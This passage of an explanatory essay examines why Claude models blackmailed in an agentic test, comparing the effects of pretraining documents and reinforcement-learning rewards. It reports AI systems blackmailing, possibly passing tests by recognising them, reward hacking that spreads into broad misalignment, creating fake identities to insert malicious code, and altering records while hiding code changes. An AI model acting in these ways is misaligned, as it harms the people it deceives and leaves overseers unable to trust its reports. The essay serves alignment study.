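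The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 correct assignments in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed, so the labels fitted two different goals, as in CoinRun. The text a model has read earlier can determine which goal it follows. When the researchers tested a large model on cases where the goals conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time after reading documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading documents about profit.

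The effect was fragile. The researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was the cheapest crew even though the charter required a different one. The model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

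Reinforcement learning also weakened the influence of the documents. After supervised training on the ambiguous assignments, another model trained on the documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than one trained on unrelated documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. These results come mainly from one artificial task, and the researchers ran most conditions only once.

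Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that models trained on constitution documents kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning. The tasks may explain the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which reinforced what the documents taught, whereas the tasks used by OpenAI and by Baines and colleagues did not reward following them. If so, what Claude's post-training rewards matters at least as much as the stories in its pretraining data.

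### Reactions and the later zero scores

Much of the press coverage concerned blame. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Maybe me too’* that Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's statement by asking whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, was to blame, and then accepted some of the blame himself. Vermes asked why Anthropic blamed the rest of humanity instead of taking responsibility. The complaint is reasonable if the third explanation is right, because Anthropic chose the pretraining text and designed the safety training that left the gap. The Next Web called Anthropic's explanation plausible but doubted that it was complete.

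In October, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected a story that had presented science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail. The corrected version says that Anthropic's experiments did not isolate science fiction as the cause. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing existing text, so their results give writers little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI.

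Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, its public summary of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. A footnote lists Sonnet 4.5 as an exception, since it blackmailed in fewer than 1% of runs, and adds that later models may have read about the test during pretraining. A model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the tests. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. A model can therefore do well on tests that resemble its training and still misbehave elsewhere. In later work on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, models altered records and hid changes to code in other simulated workplaces.

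Even without these problems, a score of zero would not prove that a model never blackmails, because a limited number of runs can miss a rare failure, as in tic-tac-toe.

### Data, design and rewards

Anthropic's statement is part of a wider dispute about how far data determine a model. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, jbetker (2023) took one extreme position after nearly a year of training image and text generators at OpenAI. Networks with very different designs, trained long enough on the same data, ended up producing the same images, and jbetker concluded that a model's behaviour is determined by "your dataset, nothing else".

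The post offers this as an observation, without measurements, and limits it to models with enough parameters and training time. Those conditions exclude approximation error and most optimisation error. Without them, the claim fails in small cases such as the Game of Life, where most of Springer and Kenyon's smallest networks failed to learn the rule from correct examples. The observation also concerns outputs that resemble the training data, so it does not show what a model will do in a situation its data do not cover, such as the one in which Claude's blackmail occurred.

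In a 2021 essay, Sara Hooker argued that bias comes from models as well as data, because choices about a model's objective, architecture and compression also affect which errors it makes and whom they harm. Compressing a network, for example, can lower its accuracy only slightly overall but greatly on rare kinds of input, even though the data have not changed. The collision-avoidance networks, which were compressed from a table of correct scores, are a simple example of how model choices affect errors.

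Others mostly blame rewards. Olson (2026) argues in *AI's original sin is written into its training* that reinforcement learning teaches models to pass tests by whatever means work. Olson describes how an Anthropic model, with its restrictions on hacking removed, responded to a difficult security challenge from the British government's AI Security Institute. The model created fake identities to win software developers' trust, then tried to insert malicious code into their project. This shows that a model trained to be honest can still deceive people in pursuit of a goal, but a single incident is not enough to separate the effects of rewards and pretraining.

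Controlled experiments provide better evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking during training can lead to broader misalignment. Tice and colleagues cite this work as showing that narrow faults in realistic post-training can make a model broadly misaligned. They also found that their own pretraining method did not prevent narrow faults from spreading in this way. Baines and colleagues describe a version of Claude that researchers deliberately trained to seek rewards. It took destructive actions to get them but seemed like an ordinary model in conversation.

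Geodesic Research, which ran the pretraining experiments in Tice and colleagues' study, now thinks that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, and does not regard internet text as the main danger. It aims to give models a good starting point that survives such training.

Whether rewards count as data depends partly on how "data" is defined. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so there is no existing text to clean. If "data" includes every score and every rule for assigning scores, the claim that data determine behaviour covers most of what developers decide in training, and it no longer supports blaming internet text for the blackmail.

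### Three claims about data

Three claims in this dispute are easy to confuse: that training data influences a model's behaviour, that it is the only cause of that behaviour, and that better data would be enough to correct the behaviour.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% by adding documents to the training data, and Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with a similar method.

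The second claim is false in general, because a network's size and random starting parameters also affect its errors. The evidence points to at least two causes of Claude's blackmail, both involving data. One is expectations learned from bad text in pretraining. The other, which has better evidence, is a lack of examples of tool use in safety training.

The third claim doesn't depend on the second. Better data can correct errors that no example caused, such as mistakes with long carries. Some errors caused by missing data, such as an invented birthday, would remain with any realistic dataset.

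Training on 3 million tokens of good advice nearly eliminated the misbehaviour in the blackmail test. Finding that data took many attempts, and examples of correct decisions alone were not enough. Training on correct answers can even make a model worse, as when GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from honest programs. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. They write that developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution to prevent this.
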